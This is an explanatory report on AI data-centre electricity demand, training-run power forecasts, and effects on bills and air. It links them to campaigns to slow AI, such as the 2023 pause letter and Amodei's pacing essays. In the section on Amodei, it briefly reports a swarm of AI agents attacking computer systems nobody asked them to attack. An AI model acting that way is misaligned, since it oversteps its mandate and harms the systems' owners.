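# Data-centre electricity use and the case for slowing AI

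## What does electricity have to do with slowing down AI?

AI data centres are buildings, or campuses of buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence, and they use a great deal of electricity. Opposition to them became a force in American politics during 2026. In November, after midterm elections in which data centres were a major issue, leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium (a temporary legal ban) on building new ones. According to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), the backlash behind that call was about the environment and the cost of energy.

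Another campaign to restrain AI is several years older. Its supporters think AI itself may do serious harm, and that people may even lose control of it, so they want companies to develop more capable systems more slowly. Their best-known petitions don't mention electricity. The two campaigns could still end up restraining the same few companies, because the AI systems that frighten safety campaigners run in the data centres that local residents are angry about.

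### Why AI needs so much power

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company makes one by feeding a huge quantity of text through its computers, which adjust the model's internal numbers until the model predicts text well. This process is called training, and a training run is one continuous computation, often lasting months, that produces a model. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a simple sum or multiplication, and call the total "compute". Frontier models are those trained with the most compute at a given time.

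Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took around 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do the same work. To finish in a practical length of time, xAI ran the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, a standard AI chip made by Nvidia.

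Those chips have to exchange data constantly, so engineers pack them close together. One standard cabinet, or rack, holds 72 of them and draws over 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre draws around 10 kilowatts. Nearly all of that power ends up as heat, and fans cannot remove it fast enough, so AI data centres pump liquid coolant through metal plates fixed to the chips and expel the heat outdoors. Power figures for the same site can differ because some cover only the computers (IT power), while others include cooling and other losses (facility power). Epoch AI puts facility power 20 to 50% higher, so a site with 1 gigawatt of computers needs a supply of 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts.

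Arguments about data centres use two units. A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the total electricity used over time. A site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh, roughly as much as the city of Seattle. Real sites typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity, because chips sit idle at times and need maintenance, so a 1 GW campus uses 5.3 to 7 TWh a year.

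AI companies have more trouble getting enough power at one site than getting enough energy overall. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares the energy used in Grok 4's final training run with the amount a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. But that electricity has to arrive in one place, day and night, at a very high rate, and the local grid may have no capacity to spare. Although data centres of every kind used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, the power needed to train a frontier model has been doubling every year.

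Companies also use many times as much computing power on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs. They need more for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. A free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message takes about 0.6 watt-hours by Ostrovsky's estimate, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. But ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users by June 2026, and AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more electricity per request. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that inference takes as much as 80 to 90% of all the computing power used for AI. Restricting data centres therefore restricts the everyday use of AI as well as the development of new models.

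Companies also need to build data centres where gigawatts of power are available. The sites need not be near users, because text crosses the world in a fraction of a second, much less time than a model needs to write its answer. Where the wait for a grid connection is too long, companies generate power on site, usually with natural gas turbines. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was planned to start that way and connect to the grid later.

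### The safety case for a slowdown

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter, which had 27,565 signatories by early May, asked all AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly.

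During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, governments were to set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, and make developers liable for harm. The signatories did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale.

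The letter does not mention electricity. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, came closest by listing "environmental degradation" among the present harms of AI, after discrimination, misinformation and several others. Asked there what "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean in practice, the institute replied that most researchers regard the compute in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model is, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. The institute did not connect this to electricity, but compute needs chips, and chips need buildings and electricity, so a government that limited the buildings or the electricity might in effect limit the models. The connection is loose because the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy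 use*, and the same gigawatt can power more compute each year. Even so, it is why a dispute about power supply can also be a dispute about the pace of AI.

The laboratories did not pause, and on 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text and a much larger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defined for the institute as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures, including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, and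 Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

The 2023 request had an end date, but the 2025 one could last indefinitely. The threshold also changed from a named model to a level of ability that no system had reached, which left companies free to keep improving AI below it. The new demand required public consent as well, so a technical proof of safety would not be enough to lift the ban. A poll the institute released alongside the statement found that 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence held back until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed both texts, denied that the 2025 demand was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. That is a fair description of the scientific condition, but it somewhat understates the requirement for public consent.

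By late 2026 some of the people building AI systems had joined the call for restraint, in a milder form. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI's capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought the 2023 pause had made little sense because the models were then too weak for researchers to use the extra time to learn much about dangerous behaviour, but that they could now learn a lot in a year or two.

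His follow-up on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a law covering risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on how far AI may drive its own improvement. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios news story, he also suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. He still rejects a full halt, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build the technology first.

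Not everyone trusts Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Others think he asks too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until federal safeguards exist. The proposals range from audits to prohibition, but all of them apply to AI models and the companies that make them.

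### Three arguments about the same buildings

Critics of data centres can also make two other arguments, and political scientists call the choice among the three "framing". Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined this as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its moral character or its remedy. In one case he cited, most of the public supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question emphasised civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when the question emphasised public health.

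The remedy is the part of Entman's definition that matters most here. Under a safety framing, the danger is the AI, so the remedy is to test the models or halt them, which need not involve restricting data centres. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. Trump backed building more data centres at the same time, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The two positions are consistent if the worry is how companies control their models.

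In an environmental framing, the problem is carbon, dirty air, or the use of scarce water and land. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI hurriedly installed gas turbines to power Colossus 1, the data centre where it trained Grok 4. In an analysis for *TIME*, University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. The obvious remedies are pollution controls, a grid connection or a cleaner source of power. If xAI had adopted all of them from the start, the air would have been better, but Grok 4 would have been the same model.

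If the objection to data centres is that other customers pay for the electricity system they need, the remedy is to change who pays. The effect on household bills depends on how power plants are paid. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives the example of regions where utilities pay power plants a reservation fee based on forecasts of future demand. In those regions, a forecast of AI growth can raise household bills before anyone has built a data centre. Where plants earn money only for the electricity they deliver, the same growth does not cause the same jump. *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* (Hale, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make AI data centres pay for those upgrades, by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026.

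Objections to a data centre's electricity use can apply where the safety case for slowing AI does not, and vice versa. Suppose a company builds a 1 GW campus in a desert, runs it on its own solar panels and batteries, pays for every cable, and trains a model there that nobody can control. The neighbours would have no complaint about their air or their bills, but safety campaigners would have the most serious complaint possible. Now suppose a site in the middle of a town runs on unfiltered gas turbines and only answers customers' questions with a small, well-tested model. Residents would have every reason to object, but the 2023 letter would give its signatories no reason to.

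People can support a moratorium on construction for any of the three reasons, which blurs the lines between them. It has attracted politicians as far apart as the Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who has put forward a bill, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). A moratorium also does not fit the safety argument well, because stopping a new building does not hold an AI company to account for what it does in the buildings it already has. Turner Lee and West (2026) make that point in the title of *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. Amodei's question about the extra time applies as well. The 2023 signatories wanted a pause to write and audit safety rules, but a moratorium meant to protect household bills would end once the bills were safe, whether or not anyone had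 used the delay to test a model.

It is unclear whether complaints about power, pollution and bills could bring about the slowdown that warnings about AI have so far failed to produce, and whether that slowdown would also apply to the most capable models and last until they are safe. The votes in Washington give some reason to take the possibility seriously, since 417 members of the House agreed on a bill about electricity costs while the AI companies' safety accord remained voluntary. But a company that can afford its share of the grid could comply with the Ratepayer Protection Act and keep building as fast as before.

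## How much electricity does AI use, and how much will the largest training runs need?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres of all kinds, from web hosting to the largest AI campuses, used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. It expects the total to roughly double to 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. Over the same five years, it expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple.

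Both projections imply slower growth than in 2025. Total data-centre electricity use rose 17% that year and would need to rise only about 14% a year to reach 950 TWh. Use at AI-focused sites rose 50% in 2025, and would need to rise about 25% a year to triple in five years. The IEA thinks bottlenecks make growth much faster than projected unlikely in the near term. Data centre developers are competing for grid connections and electrical equipment, and the agency expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. The largest technology companies made over $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, and the IEA expects 75% more in 2026. That is too much for them to fund alone, so the pace of growth now also depends partly on investor sentiment. If the bottlenecks ease, the agency thinks demand after 2030 could exceed its central projection.

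Data centres' share of electricity demand is much larger in the United States. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for the power sector, projects that data centres will use 9 to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5% today. According to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), that range is 380 to 790 TWh, compared with 177 to 192 TWh in 2024. Total US demand would then grow by 2 to 3.6% a year, up from 0.8% a year between 2019 and 2024. Data centres already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI thinks they could use 41 to 59% by 2030.

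AI's share of this is harder to estimate. EPRI attributes 15 to 25% of data-centre electricity to AI, or about 1% of all US electricity. Five months later, Ostrovsky put AI at "a few percent". Epoch AI started with the number of AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, then multiplied it by each chip's rated power and by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. Running all of these chips at once would take about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. AI sites typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity, which would come to 160 to 210 TWh a year, a third or more of the IEA's figure for every data centre in the world.

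These figures are inconsistent, partly because of timing. Epoch AI counted chips sold by the end of December, including some not yet plugged in, while the IEA estimated electricity used across the whole year. AI's share was also rising quickly while all three were making their estimates. Still, any precise percentage for AI's share of electricity use is a modelled estimate, and the reasonable range is wide.

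### How forecasters build these numbers

EPRI gathers state-level data on data centres that are running, under construction or planned, then assumes that some fraction of the unfinished ones will be operating by 2030.

| EPRI scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | most | 25% | none | 9% |
| Medium | all | 75% | 10% | 13% |
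| High | all | all | 30% | 17% |

Most of the gap between 9% and 17% therefore comes from different judgements about how many proposals will be built. Discounting proposals heavily is reasonable. The IEA used satellites to track American data-centre projects that plan to generate their own power from gas, and found that developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of them. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) describes an announcement as "a claim on power". Even a finished site takes several years to fill with computers, and EPRI notes that its peak demand usually stays well below the capacity its developer advertised.

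Other forecasters start from hardware. In December 2024, researchers at the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used projected shipments of chips and equipment to estimate that data centres would use 6.7 to 12% of US electricity in 2028. EPRI considers that broadly consistent with its own scenarios. This method avoids the problem of phantom projects, but it relies on estimates of how many chips factories can make and how many customers will buy.

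Forecasts of AI's power use can depend heavily on their assumptions. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written by researchers at Epoch AI, projects AI's total power capacity in several ways, each starting from 10 GW worldwide. If chip production grows 70% a year, capacity reaches about 140 GW in 2030. If spending on AI data centres grows only 5% a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts, capacity reaches 60 GW. Extending the recent growth of Nvidia's installed chips, allowing for better efficiency, gives 120 GW.

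### How the forecasts have fared

Data-centre electricity use grew 17% in 2025, matching the IEA's projection. The agency's long-range forecast has barely changed since. In 2025 it thought AI-focused electricity use could quadruple by 2030. That use rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA now projects that it will triple by 2030, which would make it four and a half times its 2024 level.

In May 2024, EPRI's highest scenario had data centres using 9.1% of US electricity in 2030. Twenty-one months later, its lowest scenario was almost exactly that share, and the whole range had risen by about 60%, mainly because developers had announced or started so many new projects. The 2024 forecast could still turn out to be right, but the revision shows how much a careful estimate can change in less than two years.

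The 2025 EPRI paper's starting estimate may also have been too low. It assumed 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025, growing by 60 to 70% a year under most of its methods. Epoch AI later counted 30 GW. That figure includes cooling and chips sold through the end of the year, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. The EPRI paper expected US capacity to exceed 50 GW by 2030. Eleven months later, Ostrovsky wrote that American AI data centres could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. For comparison, the entire US industrial sector used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

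Mytton is sceptical of the highest scenarios. He argues that estimates of past consumption, which used to vary widely, now broadly agree, but that the extreme forecasts ignore how strongly companies want to save electricity they have to pay for. Past experience supports his scepticism, although EPRI's low scenario has already reached the level that counted as high in 2024. Even the near future has been hard to model. Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data-centre operations, notes that the upper bound in Berkeley Lab's 2024 study was about 50% above the lower bound for 2025, only a year ahead, and nearly 80% above it for 2028. Uptime partly blames operators for disclosing so little about how their equipment performs.

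### Why efficiency has not cut the total

According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, faster than any other efficiency gain it knows of in the history of energy. If people had kept using AI for the same tasks in the same quantities, its electricity use would have fallen sharply.

Chatbot conversations are a small part of the total. At Ostrovsky's 0.6 watt-hours per reply, an average American household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%. If a billion people each sent ten such messages every day, they would use about 2.2 TWh a year, less than half a percent of what data centres used in 2025. In a separate calculation, the IEA found that if a simple AI text query replaced every conventional internet search, the queries would use under 4 TWh a year.

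But generating video, reasoning at length and running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. At a thousand times Ostrovsky's figure, one request would use 0.6 kilowatt-hours, about what that household uses in half an hour. Demand is also growing fast. The major AI providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in a year. The IEA says AI's electricity use depends on how much efficiency improves, how widely AI is used and how much energy its tasks require, all of which are uncertain.

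### Power for a single training run

The power needed at one site to train one model has been rising much faster than these totals. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a cluster drawing 22 MW. xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released in 2025, on Colossus 1, which then had a peak capacity of around 150 MW.

EPRI's 2025 paper forecasts the rise with a short piece of arithmetic. The total compute in a training run equals the power of the site, multiplied by the number of operations its hardware gets from each unit of energy, multiplied by the length of the run. Grok 3 took about 4 × 10^26 operations over perhaps 120 days. At a full 150 MW, that is roughly 260 billion operations per joule. Turned around, the relation gives the power a run needs:

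power = compute ÷ (operations per unit of energy × length of run)

Because these quantities multiply and divide, their yearly growth rates do too:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

If training compute quadruples in a year while hardware becomes 40% more efficient and runs last 26% longer, the power needed for a run grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.40 × 1.26), or about 2.27. Those are roughly the historical rates, and the power used by frontier runs grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year from 2018 to 2025, so the formula describes the past fairly well.

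The formula has no separate term for better training methods. Researchers have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about threefold each year. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model that matched or beat a leading Meta model with about a tenth of the compute, using around 3 MW of power. Such savings would slow the growth in power demand only if companies responded by using less compute. So far they have trained more capable models instead, and every large American cloud company raised its AI investment plans after DeepSeek's success.

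To look ahead, EPRI needed a value for each growth rate:

- **Compute.** The compute in frontier runs has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9, and EPRI assumes the trend continues to 2030. This is the most fragile input. Costs have been growing about 2.4 times a year, and at that rate a single training cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. EPRI considers a slowdown almost certain by the 2030s and can't rule one out sooner.
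- **Efficiency.** Nine widely used AI chips improved by 40% a year, and a larger set of 47 chips by 26%. EPRI takes the average, 33%, as its low case. For its high case it adds a switch to less precise arithmetic, in which the chip stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16. That could double the work done per unit of energy, and spread over five years it lifts the yearly gain to 52%.
- **Run length.** Runs have been getting 26 to 50% longer each year, and many now last about 100 days. EPRI expects growth of only 10 to 20% a year from here, because a company that spends too long on one model falls behind rivals that release every few months. It also cites a calculation that no run should last more than 14 to 15 months, since a competitor who started later on better hardware would finish at the same time with a better model.

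If efficiency improves and runs lengthen at the fastest rates, power grows by a factor of 4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.20), or 2.3, a year. At the slowest rates, it grows by a factor of 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10), or 2.9. EPRI also allowed for uncertainty in compute growth by repeatedly drawing random values for all three rates and combining them. The median result was a factor of 2.6 a year, and four-fifths of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9.

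The forecast is faster than the historical trend mostly because of run length. Longer runs let a company do more computing on the same site, so if runs stop getting much longer, it needs a bigger site to keep compute growing at the same pace. This is the weakest step in the reasoning, as EPRI acknowledges, because the three rates are not independent. A company that can't extend its runs might build faster or settle for less compute. More computing per watt might encourage larger runs instead of saving power. EPRI therefore shows the historical trend of 2.2 times a year alongside its model, as a more cautious alternative.

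### Why the forecast is 4 to 16 GW

Epoch AI and EPRI concluded that, at these rates, the largest training runs will each need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Applying the same growth rates to Grok 3's 150 MW gives a much higher 2030 figure, about 8 to 31 GW, because the starting point is different.

| Power in early 2025 | 2030, at 2.2 times a year | 2030, at 2.6 times a year | 2030, at 2.9 times a year |
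|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW (EPRI's trend line) | 4 GW | 10 GW | 16 GW |
| 150 MW (Grok 3) | 8 GW | 18 GW | 31 GW |

An appendix to the 2025 paper explains the lower start. Epoch AI knows the power demand of only a few frontier models, so it fitted a trend going back to 2012, using the five models with the most compute at each date among those whose power it could estimate. This trend understates the power demand of the largest model, so Epoch AI shifted the line up to a level that about one run in five would exceed. The adjusted line reached about 80 MW at the start of 2025, but Grok 3's power demand was nearly twice that.

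Starting from a trend line makes sense if Grok 3 was unusually large for its date, because five years of compounding magnifies any fluke in the starting point. But record-breaking runs are what matter for forecasting the single largest run, so 4 to 16 GW could be too low. The disagreement is smaller than the table suggests, because Grok 3 was only seven to ten months ahead of the trend line at these growth rates. On the slowest path, starting from 150 MW would bring the first 4 GW run in early 2029 instead of early 2030.

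The top of the range is also doubtful because EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply that much power, and it says it is unclear whether 10 GW runs are feasible by 2030. A 16 GW run would need over 1% of US generating capacity. The largest US power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW, so the run would have to draw on several plants and would probably be spread across several campuses linked by fibre-optic cable.

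### What companies have built since

Epoch AI tracks the record for IT power, the power available to the computers alone, at a single AI site. The record was 237 MW in August 2024, at Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska. In September 2026 Epoch AI put it at about 950 MW and calculated that it had been doubling every ten months, or growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. That growth rate is near the bottom of the range forecast for training runs.

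The newest figures are higher. Epoch AI's database, updated on 23 November 2026, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to xAI (now SpaceXAI), as the largest site at 1,246 MW. It is followed by the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic, at 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, at 824 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), last updated on 6 November, ranks New Carlisle first and lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW. The later figure for Colossus 2, 1,246 MW, is the better one to use, though with some care.

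Estimates of a data centre's power are uncertain because companies rarely publish the figure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers buy satellite images, count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove. Where the number and type of chips are known, the researchers use a more reliable method, multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. At a Google site in Omaha, the cooling estimate almost exactly matched a permit document. At Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 GW, an impossible figure for the building. They expect four in five of their estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. That range is roughly 890 to 1,740 MW for Colossus 2 and 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle, so it is not certain which site is larger.

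The companies have roughly kept to their schedules. In 2025, OpenAI planned for Abilene to reach 1.2 GW during 2026. The site's 824 MW of computers, plus 20 to 40% for cooling and other overhead, comes to about 1.0 to 1.15 GW. Amazon and Anthropic planned about 450 MW at New Carlisle in 2025 and had 626 MW of IT power there by that December.

Epoch AI also lists the largest sites on which construction has started, by the IT power they should have when complete:

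| Site | Main users | Planned IT power | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

The forecast includes cooling, so the Wisconsin figure needs about 20% added for comparison, giving 2.7 GW in spring 2028. The forecast implies that the largest single run at that date will need 1.1 to 2.9 GW, so this one campus could cover almost the whole range if the company used all of it for one run. Companies often divide a site among many jobs, however, so a record site does not imply a record run. For the end of 2026, the forecast implies a largest run of about 390 to 670 MW, while Colossus 2 could draw 1.5 GW or more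 including cooling. Construction evidence supports the forecast's growth rate better than it supports any particular run size.

Epoch AI also found what it calls weak evidence of a slowdown. Expansions at New Carlisle and Colossus 2 keep roughly to the trend of doubling every ten months into early 2027, but the three sites that should set records in 2028 each have about half the power that the trend predicts. A separate line that Epoch AI fitted to the planned sites gives growth of 1.5 times a year, or a doubling about every 20 months. The evidence is weak because the ten-month trend is fitted to only six past records, in two of which New Carlisle broke its own record, and because planned sites may be finished earlier or later than expected.

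Even if the record grew only 1.5 times a year after the Wisconsin site opens, it would reach about 4.4 GW of IT power by the start of 2030, enough for one site to supply the bottom of the forecast's 4 to 16 GW range. Anthropic's 2025 prediction that frontier training would need linked clusters drawing 5 GW in total by 2027 looks harder to meet. Epoch AI's list has no site above about 1.5 GW of IT power before 2028, so a run of that size would have to spread over at least three of the world's largest campuses.

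Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has been doubling every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. Its power has grown 2.3 times a year, so efficiency has improved by around 43% a year, within EPRI's range of 33 to 52%. If runs also get 10 to 20% longer each year, a single site could support compute growth of about 3.6 to 3.9 times a year. EPRI's central forecast assumes 4.2, slightly more than the largest individual sites have been delivering.

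### A small share of the world's electricity, a large share of a city's

A 100-day training run at a 1 GW site would use at most 2.4 TWh (1 GW × 2,400 hours), since sites rarely draw their full capacity all the time. This is small in terms of annual energy, at about 0.5% of the electricity that all data centres used in 2025 and less than 0.01% of what the world uses in a year.

Colossus 1's 150 MW draw was about 5% of the peak demand of Memphis's utility, so a 1 GW training run in the same city would add about a third. Power plants, substations and transmission lines often take many years to plan and build, while a data centre can open in two or three. AI sites are also hard to supply because their demand changes so quickly. The IEA reports that their computers repeatedly change their draw by more than half of the site's rated capacity within a second. Operators are installing batteries to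 absorb these swings, and the IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

Larger training runs would add noticeably to annual electricity use. On EPRI's assumptions, runs in 2030 would last about 200 days. A 4 GW run of that length would use up to 19 TWh, or 2% of the IEA's projection for all data centres that year, and a 16 GW run would use up to 77 TWh, or 8%. By then, training a single model could use as much electricity as a small country does in a year, and several companies may be training models of that size at the same time. These are still modest shares of the world's electricity, and the effect on bills and emissions depends on where the power plants are and what fuel they use.

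### How companies divide their compute

The final run that produces a model takes only a small part of its developer's compute. According to Ostrovsky, Epoch AI researchers found that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute at each of the three companies they studied, OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. That spending does not include inference.

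Estimates of the division between training and inference range widely:

| Whose compute | Date | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Google, energy for machine learning | 2022, covering three years | 60% inference, 40% training |
| Facebook, AI power capacity | 2022 | 70% inference, 20% training, 10% experiments |
| OpenAI, projected spending | 2024 | $3 billion training, $2 billion inference, $1 billion research |
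| AI power overall | 2025 | roughly a third each for training, experiments and inference |

The first three rows come from disclosures and press reports that EPRI collected, and the last is Epoch AI's own estimate. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 80 to 90% for inference that Tanner and colleagues cited, partly because they cover different companies. A company like Facebook, whose AI in 2022 mostly ranked posts and advertisements for billions of people, did a lot of inference and little frontier training, while OpenAI in 2024 was spending heavily to build its next models. Estimates for the whole industry also include the many firms that run AI models but never train large ones.

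According to one theoretical argument, the split between training and inference should stay fairly even at companies that do both. A company can use compute to train a better model or to let an existing model work longer on each answer, and each use makes the other more valuable. A better model gives better answers for the same amount of inference, and more users give a company more reason to improve the model, so neither share should shrink to almost nothing. EPRI accepts this argument with reservations, because agents and reasoning models are quickly increasing demand for inference, and training's share would fall if training runs stopped growing. It concludes that the split in 2030 is unclear.

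Even so, a frontier model's final training run is only a minority of a company's electricity use. If inference takes half of the compute and the final run takes less than a quarter of the rest, the run uses less than an eighth of the total. A utility serving a training campus shouldn't expect demand to fall when the run ends. The chips cost far more than the electricity, so the company moves them to experiments, smaller models or users' requests, and the campus keeps drawing power all year.

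## Do data centres raise bills, pollute the air or warm the climate?

A campus that draws hundreds of megawatts all year can affect its neighbours' electricity bills, air and water, and adds to the world's carbon emissions. The evidence for these harms is uneven. Air pollution around data centres that generate their own power is local, and researchers have documented it in Memphis. Data centres' carbon emissions are small on a world scale but growing. The effect on bills is the most disputed. Growing demand for electricity was associated with lower American prices up to 2024, but prices have since jumped in a region with many data centres.

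### How a new customer changes the price

An electricity bill covers the cost of generating power and delivering it. Much of the delivery cost is fixed, because a utility has to maintain its lines and substations however much electricity flows through them. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on fixed costs and sells 10 TWh, which works out to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre then buys another 1 TWh and needs no new equipment, the figure falls to 9.1 cents and every customer gains. If the utility has to spend an extra $200 million a year to serve the data centre and spreads the cost evenly, the figure rises to 10.9 cents. The break-even point is an extra $100 million a year, or 10 cents for each kilowatt-hour the data centre buys.

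Generation works in a similar way. A grid with spare power plants can serve a new customer cheaply, while a grid without them has to run its most expensive plants more often or build new ones. The IEA compares steady demand to a full aeroplane, which lets an airline charge less per seat. Data centres run day and night, so in principle they can lower the average cost of power. But they are built faster than power plants, and their owners often ask for a larger connection than they use at first. A utility can build for demand that arrives late or never, and its other customers may pay for the unused capacity.

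### State prices up to 2024

Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, tested which effect had been stronger. The study, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, covers the 48 contiguous states. The researchers used regression, a statistical method for separating several influences, to relate the change in each state's average inflation-adjusted price between 2019 and 2024 to growth in electricity sales and seven other factors. The other factors included rooftop solar, state renewable-energy mandates, dependence on natural gas, and whether the state was California.

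A 10% increase in electricity sales was associated with a price 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, with a standard error of 0.1 cents. Utilities had been spending heavily on old lines that needed repair or replacement regardless of demand, and states with growing demand could spread that cost over more sales. National prices rose 23% over the five years, roughly in line with inflation, and real prices fell in 31 of the 48 states. The largest increase, 6.2 cents in California, came mostly from the cost of preventing and insuring against wildfires.

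The result is good evidence that rising demand need not push prices up, but weaker evidence about data centres and household bills. When Wiser and colleagues analysed residential prices alone, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Businesses accounted for most of the growth in demand, and utilities had tended to divide costs in ways that favoured large customers, so households may have received little of the benefit. The study also had only 48 observations and measured growth in total demand, not just demand from data centres. High prices might have reduced demand, rather than growth in demand lowering prices, although the researchers think this effect was small because customers change their electricity use only slightly over five years in response to price.

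The other difficulty is that Wiser and colleagues studied a period when American electricity demand was growing slowly. EPRI expects it to grow several times faster in the years to 2030, and Wiser and colleagues say it is unclear whether their finding will hold when growth is that fast. Ostrovsky adds that Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres use an unusually large share of the electricity, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. Data centres can therefore become a big part of a state's demand without raising prices much, at least while the state has spare capacity.

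### The price jump in PJM

The strongest evidence that data centres raise bills comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid across 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia. E&E News' *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025* (2026) put the total cost of wholesale power there at $80.5 billion for the year. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, blamed current and planned data centres and called the price impacts "very large" and "not reversible". In the first quarter of 2026, a megawatt-hour cost $136.53, 76% more than a year earlier.

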